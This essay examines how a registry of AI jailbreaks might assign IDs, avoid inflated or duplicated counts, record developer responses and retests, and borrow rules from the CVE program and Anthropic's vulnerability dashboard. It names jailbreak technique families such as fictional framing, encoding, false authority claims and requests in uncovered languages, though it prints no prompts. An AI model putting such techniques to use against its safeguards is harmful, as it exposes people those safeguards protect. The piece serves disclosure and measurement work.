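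Security firms have a commercial reason to announce jailbreaks. Two start-ups reported jailbreaks of GPT-5 within a day of its release, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025). One of them, NeuralTrust, combined storytelling with Echo Chamber, a technique it had introduced that June. A registry that counted each technique once per model could give NeuralTrust a new ID for the same technique whenever a developer released a model.

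Companies already advertise large totals. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* mentions 8.5 million conversations from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to test it. The Chinese AI company Z.ai's *披露账本* ("Disclosure Ledger") gives a total of 2,436 flaws in ordinary software, but only 53 are public, so outsiders can check about 2% of them.

A total can also rise because people search harder. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, found that a group of notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious CVEs in June 2026. This was about 3.5 times the monthly record before the introduction of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic's partners used to look for software flaws. Many of the flaws had probably existed for years. Similarly, a tool that found jailbreaks automatically could fill a registry without any model becoming less safe.

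Bounties affect where people look. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for certain jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. A rise in IDs for such jailbreaks might therefore be due to a larger reward. Programmes that pay for each finding, such as 0DIN, also give reporters a reason to present one jailbreak as several.

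Peer reviewers could add to the pressure. Many of the security researchers surveyed by Schloegel and colleagues thought someone verifies a flaw before it gets a CVE ID. Reviewers of jailbreak papers might assume the same about a new registry, though nobody has tested this.

### How a registry could clarify results

A registry could help when papers use different names for the same attack. If Inception and DeepInception had public entries with example prompts, anyone could compare them and ask for the entries to be merged. Readers can't make that comparison from two success rates alone.

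An entry could also record dates and the developer's response, which published success rates usually leave out. The CERT Coordination Center told most of the affected companies about the two jailbreaks on 6 March 2025 and published its note on 25 April. DeepSeek replied that it considered the first a "traditional jailbreak attack", not a flaw in the system's architecture. The reply shows that DeepSeek accepted that the jailbreak worked but disagreed about what to call it. In the software studies, by contrast, researchers often had to search bug trackers to find out what a maintainer thought.

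Public entries would make it easier to retest a jailbreak after a fix. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium, plans to publish attacks as code that others can run to check its benchmark. Gray Swan runs its benchmarks on each new model. In November 2026, it reported a 1.4% chance that one attempt would break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons, and a 5.7% chance for Gemini 4 Neon. But it withholds the test items to keep them out of training data. A registry would create the same conflict, because outsiders need the prompts to check an entry, but developers could use them to block the exact wording.

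A registry could also use human judges. A paper that tests eight attacks on three models produces thousands of answers, but a registry entry needs only enough answers to show that one jailbreak works, so a specialist could read them all. This would avoid many of the errors that automatic judges make, provided the number of entries stayed manageable.

A severity rating could also stop readers from treating every ID as equal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a system that grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Anthropic has published an early draft of a severity framework it is developing with partners. Both systems can be used without deciding how many jailbreaks exist.

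The same is true of measuring what an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its tests, reports that an attacker could break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Those results are more useful to someone choosing a model than a total count of flaws. A registry would be more useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular jailbreak is new or still works.

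### Who would assign the IDs?

The people who report jailbreaks want different things. Academics want to show that their results are new and important, bounty hunters want payments, and security firms want customers. AI laboratories want their own models to look safe, but they may also want credit for finding flaws in other companies' models. The table gives the most likely effect of these incentives when only developers assign IDs, when anyone can, and when a neutral body does.

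| Reporter | Only developers assign | Anyone may assign | A neutral body assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Publish without IDs if developers refuse them | Split one technique into many IDs | Submit variants and argue against merging them |
| Bounty hunters | Report only what developers pay for | Claim every variant separately | Submit every variant in case it counts |
| Security firms | Announce jailbreaks under their own names | Register old techniques again for each new model | Use accepted entries as publicity |
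| AI laboratories | Leave out embarrassing flaws | Number rivals' flaws more readily than their own | Dispute entries or do not reply |
| Likely total | Much too low | Much too high | Fewer duplicates, but many gaps |

If only developers assigned IDs, most entries would probably be sound, judging by software, where companies almost never withdraw the CVE IDs they give their own products. But evidence from AI companies suggests that many jailbreaks would be missing. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes them, and Piao and colleagues class 39% of AI companies as restrictive because they reject reports of AI flaws or provide no channel for them. Among the policies that address these flaws, only 45% accept reports of harmful output and 17% accept reports of hallucinations.

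FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release. Gleave, who leads it, says the laboratories listen but still dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act.

This arrangement would also distort comparisons between papers. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from the earlier example, gives an ID to every jailbreak it can reproduce, while its rival Birch gives none. A researcher who tests Alder's models would then appear to have found more jailbreaks than a researcher who tests Birch's. This prediction is based on an analogy with software companies that avoid CVEs to protect their reputations, and nobody has measured the effect for jailbreaks.

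The evidence for inflation under open assignment comes from software. The CVE program restricts who can assign IDs, but some CNAs check so little that the result is similar to open assignment. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. Those 54 still reached the US government's vulnerability database, and one received the maximum severity score of 10. But assigning IDs for other people's products does not always produce such results. In the 2025 study, maintainers agreed with nearly all the records from GitHub, GitLab and similar CNAs.

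A jailbreak registry open to everyone would probably have a different mix of errors. Fabricated jailbreaks would be fairly easy to expose, because other people could try the prompts. Duplicates would be the bigger problem, since each variant might work. The weakest prediction in the table is that laboratories would assign numbers to rivals' flaws more readily than to their own. It follows from their incentives and from Z.ai's interest in other people's software, but no direct evidence supports it.

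In one of a few real cases involving a neutral body, the CERT Coordination Center gave two jailbreaks a single number, VU#667211, with a suffix for each. The note lists eight affected services for the first, called Inception, and seven for the second, in which a user asks how the chatbot should not reply. Someone could therefore count one note, two techniques or 15 pairs of technique and service. A researcher who reported the flaws and wanted a high total would have preferred a separate ID for each pair.

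The same note shows how incomplete such records can be. Six of the seven companies with their own entries had given no statement, and the note lists their status as unknown. Elsewhere it says that various companies had provided statements and changed their services. DeepSeek appears in the list of affected services, but its own entry for Inception reads "Not Affected". MITRE's CVE records have similar gaps, because MITRE often has to number flaws without hearing from the maintainer. Records from both software and AI therefore support the prediction of gaps, though the AI evidence is only a few notes.

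An outside body may also give an ID to something the developer does not accept as a flaw. In December 2023 the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to companies, told OpenAI about a way to get ChatGPT to describe people or things in a picture against its policy. OpenAI replied the same day that such flaws were outside the scope of its bounty programme. Zero Day Initiative (2023) published an advisory anyway, with its own number and a medium severity score of 6.5, but no CVE ID. A total that included such cases would count policy disagreements alongside flaws that everyone accepts.

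### Forty IDs against four

Suppose two papers test the same Alder chatbot. Paper A lists 40 IDs and paper B lists 4, so a reader who compares the totals will think A found ten times as much.

Alder's engineers then look for repairs. One change stops all of Paper A's jailbreaks that use fiction, and two more stop the rest. Paper B's four jailbreaks have nothing in common, and each needs its own repair.

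| Paper | Jailbreaks | IDs | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Different fictional scenes | 25 | 1 |
| A | Different ways of encoding the request | 10 | 1 |
| A | Different false claims of authority | 5 | 1 |
| B | A request split across several messages | 1 | 1 |
| B | A request hidden in a picture | 1 | 1 |
| B | A request placed after the part that the filter reads | 1 | 1 |
| B | A request in a language that the filter does not cover | 1 | 1 |

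Merging the IDs that share a repair leaves paper A with three and paper B with four, which reverses their ranking. These numbers are invented, but something similar has happened in fuzzing, where MemLock obtained six CVE IDs for one bug in mjs.

In *VDB Woes*, a series on the difficulties of running vulnerability databases, Jericho (2026) calls the choice of what counts as a separate vulnerability "abstraction". Jericho says that even a basic statistic, such as the number of vulnerabilities in a year, requires a clear policy on abstraction. If a registry let reporters choose how finely to divide their findings, Papers A and B could both follow its rules and still not be comparable.

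Merging jailbreaks that share a repair doesn't show which paper is better, though. Paper A's fiction jailbreak might work on nearly every request, while all four of Paper B's might work on only a few. The count also depends on how Alder repairs its chatbot. Paper A's total could fall to one if Alder retrained the chatbot, or return to 40 if Alder blocked each wording separately.

### Where software is a poor guide

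A jailbreak is usually easier to demonstrate than an exploitable software bug. The prompt and its answer are enough, whereas a crash in Quillon proves little until someone works out how an attacker could use it. A registry would therefore rely less on the developer to confirm that a report is real.

A registry would still need experts for some topics, because a reader without training in chemistry may be unable to tell a working recipe from a plausible one. It would also have to decide whether a recipe must work to count as harmful. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail. Under StrongREJECT's criteria, an answer with nothing specific or convincing scores zero. The same prompt could therefore qualify for an ID under one definition but not the other.

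AI developers are also easier to find than many software maintainers. Some of the weakest CVE records in academic papers concerned abandoned projects and old devices. A handful of large companies make the most widely used chatbots, and they have staff who could answer a registry's questions. The six missing statements in the CERT Coordination Center's note suggest that many would not answer without a reason to.

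The most important difference is that it is harder to tell whether a jailbreak has been fixed, because a chatbot may refuse a request many times and then answer it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a test in which researchers sent 50 plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each. For half of the requests, one judge, using StrongREJECT's criteria, rated at least one answer harmful. A developer who tested each request once might have concluded that the model was safe.

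In an earlier CERT Coordination Center note, Cullen writes that OpenAI "has mitigated" a jailbreak of ChatGPT. The note includes a statement from OpenAI about its continuing work on safety, but still lists the company's status as "Unknown". The statement does not explain what OpenAI changed, so nobody outside the company could have merged the jailbreak with others that the same change had stopped.

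The comparison between papers A and B has the same weakness. Only Alder knows which repair stopped which jailbreak, so only Alder can say whether the 40 IDs should be merged into three. Alder also has a reason to prefer the lower number.

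## What rules would make a count of AI flaws usable?

A registry could decide what evidence an entry needs, though it probably could not make Alder reveal which repair stopped which jailbreak. Conferences could decide how papers may use the total. Researchers have already proposed such rules for CVEs, and the CVE Program has written stricter ones for AI companies that find bugs in software. A useful rule would have prevented at least one of the weak records described earlier.

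### Rules for papers and their reviewers

*SoK*, the 2024 review of fuzzing papers, gives the simplest advice. Ideally, only maintainers should request CVE IDs. If they don't, researchers should link to the bug report instead and never request several IDs for one bug. Under this rule, the MemLock paper would have cited one bug report about mjs instead of six CVE IDs. The rule works less well for companies with private bug trackers, because readers may have neither an ID nor a report to look up.

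*Fuzzing Evaluation Guidelines*, a checklist by the same team (fuzz-evaluator), tells researchers to run other fuzzers on the same program with the same computing resources. Otherwise a tool may look good only because nobody had fuzzed that program before. Jailbreak papers need a similar comparison that gives older attacks as many attempts as the new one.

*SoK* also suggests reporting bugs anonymously, so that reviewers can read the reports without learning who wrote the paper. Reviewers of the SoFi paper could then have seen the browser developers' rejections. The survey by Schloegel and colleagues suggests that many researchers would accept anonymous reports. Of 102 respondents, 73 agreed that letting reviewers inspect the bugs is a way to show real-world impact, while 52 said the same of a high number of bugs. More than half (54%) also wanted authors to hide CVE IDs during review.

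Schloegel and colleagues make six recommendations, some of which are alternatives to each other. The most drastic would ban authors from mentioning their CVEs in a submitted paper. Authors could still describe the vendor's response and add the IDs after acceptance. The ban would help researchers whose bugs are in projects that never assign CVEs. But authors could write "40 vulnerabilities" instead of "40 CVEs", and the survey's experiment found no significant difference between the two words.

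A milder recommendation is to make authors state which CNA assigned each ID, who requested it and why. Reviewers could then look more closely at IDs that authors requested from MITRE or VulDB without involving the maintainer. They would need some guidance, since about half the respondents did not know that the CNA's name is public. The researchers also considered requiring a severity score but noted that critics find these scores inconsistent.

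Schloegel and colleagues also recommend a change to artifact evaluation, in which a separate group of reviewers checks a paper's code and data after acceptance. They want this group to check the CVEs too, and suggest that a paper with mostly questionable CVEs could have to publish a correction. MemLock earned two badges in artifact evaluation despite its redundant CVEs, so checking the code is not enough. A CVE check would probably have caught the paper labelled Opposed-1, because the record for one of its 18 IDs had been rejected by June 2023, at least six months before the paper could have been submitted. The check would not help with reserved records, which are still blank.

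### What the CVE Program asks of AI laboratories

The recommendations for papers change little about the organisations that assign IDs. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets extra conditions for leading AI companies that want to assign IDs to flaws they discover in other people's software. It does not cover jailbreaks of the AI models.

The volume of new CVEs is a reasonable concern for the program. Jerry Gamblin expects 70,135 in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

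Suppose a laboratory's model finds the overflow in Quillon. The laboratory must provide reproducible evidence, and a person must validate the finding. The laboratory must also link to Quillon's code or download page and describe the affected versions as usefully as it can. These requirements should have stopped the 54 invented flaws that JFrog exposed.

Next, the laboratory has to find out who should assign the ID. If Quillon's maintainer is a CNA, the laboratory must leave the decision to the maintainer. If Quillon's security policy names another CNA, the laboratory must work with that one unless its terms make this impossible. Otherwise it tells the maintainer that any suitable CNA can assign the ID. If none has done so after 72 hours, the laboratory may assign the ID and publish the record itself.

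The notice would have helped curl's developers, who learned of CVE-2020-19909 only after its publication. But the laboratory can go ahead if the maintainer doesn't reply, and a volunteer may be away for more than three days. Three days is also too short for many repairs. Even among the OSS-Fuzz bugs that maintainers fixed, about half took longer than five days. The pilot therefore also requires a documented disclosure process for medium- and high-severity flaws.

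The laboratory must check for duplicates, which might have prevented the six MemLock IDs, but the pilot does not specify how to compare two findings. The laboratory must also consider whether anyone is likely to use the software in a way that exposes the flaw, and should not assign an ID if outsiders could reach the bug only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. This rule would probably have excluded the curl bug, whereas the ordinary CNA rules favour assigning an ID when there is doubt.

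Severity has to be validated only "where practical", which may be too weak a rule for AI-generated reports. At the CVE Program's July forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that such reports can inflate severity, especially when a model gives a score without working through the criteria.

After six months, the CVE Program will review the pilot's results, risks, workload and value to people who use CVE records. It may then continue, change or end the pilot. It has set no numerical targets, so the laboratories do not know what would count as failure. One obvious measure would be the share of the laboratories' records that maintainers later dispute.

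### Which requirements work for a model?

Most of the pilot's requirements would be useful for jailbreaks, but some need changes.

| Requirement for software bugs | Use for jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Reproducible evidence | Needed, with the number of attempts as well as the successes |
| Human validation | Needed, because automatic judges often misread answers |
| Affected versions | Possible for open-weight models; hosted chatbots may need a test date instead |
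| Duplicate checks | Needed, but by technique, since wordings are easy to change |
| Leaving the ID to the maintainer's CNA | Unsuitable, because the developer could refuse every entry |
| A 72-hour wait | Useful as notice, but too short as a general deadline for repairs |
| A proposed fix | Seldom possible for outsiders, who cannot change a hosted model |
| A review after six months | Useful, with targets set in advance |

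The biggest change is that the maintainer's CNA should no longer be able to block an entry. Under the pilot's rule, OpenAI could keep every jailbreak of its models out of the registry. A developer should get the first chance to respond, and the entry should include its response.

This gives the developer less power than a software maintainer has under the pilot, but outsiders can test a jailbreak without the developer's help. They may still disagree with the developer about whether the result matters, so the registry should count disputed entries separately.

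The pilot's question about realistic use also needs rewording. For a jailbreak, the question should be whether the attack works better than sending the plain request the same number of times. Otherwise, a registry could list a jailbreak that adds nothing, since repeating a plain request sometimes works too.

### Seventy-five records or 5,087 findings

Even sound entries can produce a misleading total. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in widely used software with its Claude Mythos Preview model, shows how much the total depends on the way people count.

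In spring 2026 the security company VulnCheck tried to find out which CVEs had come from Anthropic's Glasswing project. Anthropic had published no complete list, so VulnCheck searched all CVE records for Anthropic's name and found 75. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools, such as Claude Code, or in other companies' integrations. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their partners, and 28 of those concerned flaws in Firefox. Only one record was explicitly linked to Glasswing.

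Someone could therefore have cited 75, 40 or 1 as the result. The credits are unreliable because each CNA fills them in differently. One of the 40 records, for a flaw in OpenSSL, also credits two researchers at Aisle, another company, so both companies could count it. A search of public records also misses flaws that are still secret.

Anthropic then began publishing its own figures by stage. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the first ones, from 22 May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The company had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects, and to its knowledge the projects had patched 97. Of those, 88 had a CVE record or a GitHub Security Advisory, which has its own kind of identifier.

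The table compares these figures with Anthropic's (2026) figures for 2 November. The number of candidates in May and the split between checked and unchecked reports come from Garrity's analysis for VulnCheck, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported after an outside check | 467 | 1,862 |
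| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | Not available | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Identifiers | 88, for patched flaws only | 733, for all findings |

The stages show that 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws in Anthropic's total had no independent check and may include false positives. Given only the total, readers might think Anthropic had proved that all 5,087 exist. In May, according to Garrity, maintainers had asked for the unchecked reports. The stages also show that patching lags behind reporting. Projects had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May, though many reports may have been too recent for a fix.

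Readers still need the definitions. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "acknowledged by maintainer" means only that the maintainer replied. Outside security firms judged 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be real, but that percentage includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It should not be applied to all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes the more serious ones.

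The numbers of identifiers for May and November cannot be compared. The November count is higher than the number of patched flaws because it includes unpatched flaws and adds 230 CVE records to 503 GitHub advisories, even though one finding may have both. At least four findings have two CVE IDs each. One of these, a FreeBSD flaw, has two separate faults listed in its title, so two IDs may be correct.

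A count by stage can also go down. The number of reported flaws fell from October to November because Anthropic found that many reports duplicated its other findings and stopped counting them. Someone who knew only the number of CVE IDs would not have noticed the drop.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with a hash for each finding. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one letter of the text changes the code. When Anthropic later publishes the details, readers can check that they match the hash. A match proves that nobody altered the finding after the hash appeared, but not that the flaw is real or that Anthropic found it on the date given, which comes from the company's own records.

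The dashboard made specific criticism possible. About three weeks after its launch, Garrity noted that it showed only 27 fixed findings and that ten others had passed Anthropic's 90-day disclosure deadline. It linked only 14 findings to a CVE and omitted CVE-2026-4747, the one flaw publicly tied to Glasswing. By November it included that CVE. Garrity also found that some patches predated Anthropic's report of the flaw. Under its current definition, the dashboard counts only patches that arrive after the report, though a maintainer might still have found the flaw independently.

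Jailbreak papers could also report their results by stage. If papers A and B had given the number of techniques as well as the number of IDs, readers would have known that A had three techniques and B had four without waiting for Alder to explain its repairs. Further stages could give the number of techniques the developer had reproduced and the number that still worked on a later date.

### A record for one jailbreak

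The following invented record describes the fiction technique on Alder Large. It covers the whole technique, so new wordings would not get separate IDs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | EXAMPLE-17 |
| Model and date | Alder Large, public chat service, no version number; tested on 3 March 2026 |
| Technique family | Fiction: the user presents a forbidden request as a scene in a novel |
| Successes over attempts | 120 of 500 (24%): 50 requests, ten attempts each |
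| Requests with at least one success | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Plain requests, same number of attempts | 5 of 500 (1%), on 3 of 50 requests |
| Judge | Two people read every answer; a success had to give specific, usable help |
| Related entries | EXAMPLE-12, the same technique on Birch |
| Developer's response | Alder reproduced the jailbreak on 10 March, calls it a safety issue rather than a vulnerability, and announced a new filter on 2 April |
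| Retest on 20 April, original wording | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| Retest on 20 April, new wording | 90 of 500 (18%) |
| Status | Original wording blocked; technique still works |

The record gives the success rate by attempts (24%) and by requests (70%). A paper that reported only the higher figure could look better than one that reported only the lower, even if both described the same jailbreak.

In the retest, the original prompt is no more effective than a plain request, but a reworded prompt still works on 18% of attempts. If Alder's filter had been tested only against the original prompt, the registry might have wrongly marked the entry "fixed".

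The link to EXAMPLE-12 lets readers count either one technique or two affected models. The link does not mean that the models share an underlying cause. The developer's response is separate from the test results, so Alder can dispute the label without hiding the evidence.

A paper that cites a record should give its main results as well as its ID, because reviewers need those results. A citation might read, "The fiction technique (EXAMPLE-17) worked on Alder Large in 120 of 500 attempts on 3 March 2026, compared with 5 of 500 for plain requests. Alder reproduced it. A new wording still worked in 90 of 500 attempts on 20 April."

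Researchers whose paper has several entries should report the number of techniques and the number of models separately, then how many entries each developer confirmed, disputed or ignored. They should also say if they created a new entry for an old technique on another model. The registry could hide the reporter's name during peer review so that reviewers could read the record.

### What checking costs

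Waiting for a developer's response and a retest delays publication. Anthropic's current practice for software flaws allows maintainers 90 days before disclosure. For reports from 1 January 2027, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the wait to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or less if a patch comes out sooner. The company generally waits another 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

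90 days may be too long for a hosted chatbot, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. The extra 30 days also make less sense, since the developer can update the chatbot for all its users at once. A researcher with a conference deadline could publish the entry with the status "not yet retested" and add the result later.

Publishing the prompts so that outsiders can check them is a harder problem, because anyone could then use the attack. Delaying publication until the flaw is fixed reduces the danger for a hosted chatbot, but it does much less for an open-weight model, because people can keep using the old copy after the developer releases a safer one.

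At first, the registry could publish the technique family, the success rates and a hash of the prompts, and give the prompts only to the developer and a few trusted testers. It might never publish models' answers to requests about weapons. Readers without the prompts would have to trust the testers, since a hash cannot show that a jailbreak works. The delay in publishing prompts would also leave other developers unprepared if the same technique worked on their models, so the registry would have to warn them privately.

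The checks take a lot of work. EXAMPLE-17 required 2,000 answers: 500 for the original test, 500 for the plain requests and 1,000 for the retests. Two people spending one minute each on every answer would need about 67 hours in total. At that rate, separate records for the 385 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI's tester put together for Grok 4.5 would take more than 25,000 hours. A registry would have to merge variants before people read the answers. Software could also remove obvious refusals, provided somebody checked a sample of them.

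Anthropic has had the same difficulty with software. It brought in six outside firms to check its findings, but says human review still limits how many it can disclose. Garrity estimated in June that clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace up to then. Between May and November, the number of candidate flaws grew by almost 15,000, and the number reported grew by about 3,500.

Much of the burden then falls on maintainers. According to the CVE Program's summary of its forum, triage, the sorting and checking of reports, is the main bottleneck, and participants described burnout among the people who do it. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation argued that organisations which depend on open-source software should contribute expertise, patches and tools. Ayala's team is developing MINT, a program that checks, before a person reads a report, whether the files and functions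 it names exist. A jailbreak registry could similarly run each submitted prompt automatically and send back those that never work.

If reporters paid for the human checks, large companies could afford many more entries than university researchers could. Developers have more money and would benefit from reliable reports, but a developer that chose its own checkers could favour those who rejected embarrassing entries. It would be fairer for several developers to pay into a shared fund and for the registry to choose the checkers. If the fund could not cover every entry, the checkers could examine a random sample and publish the share that failed.
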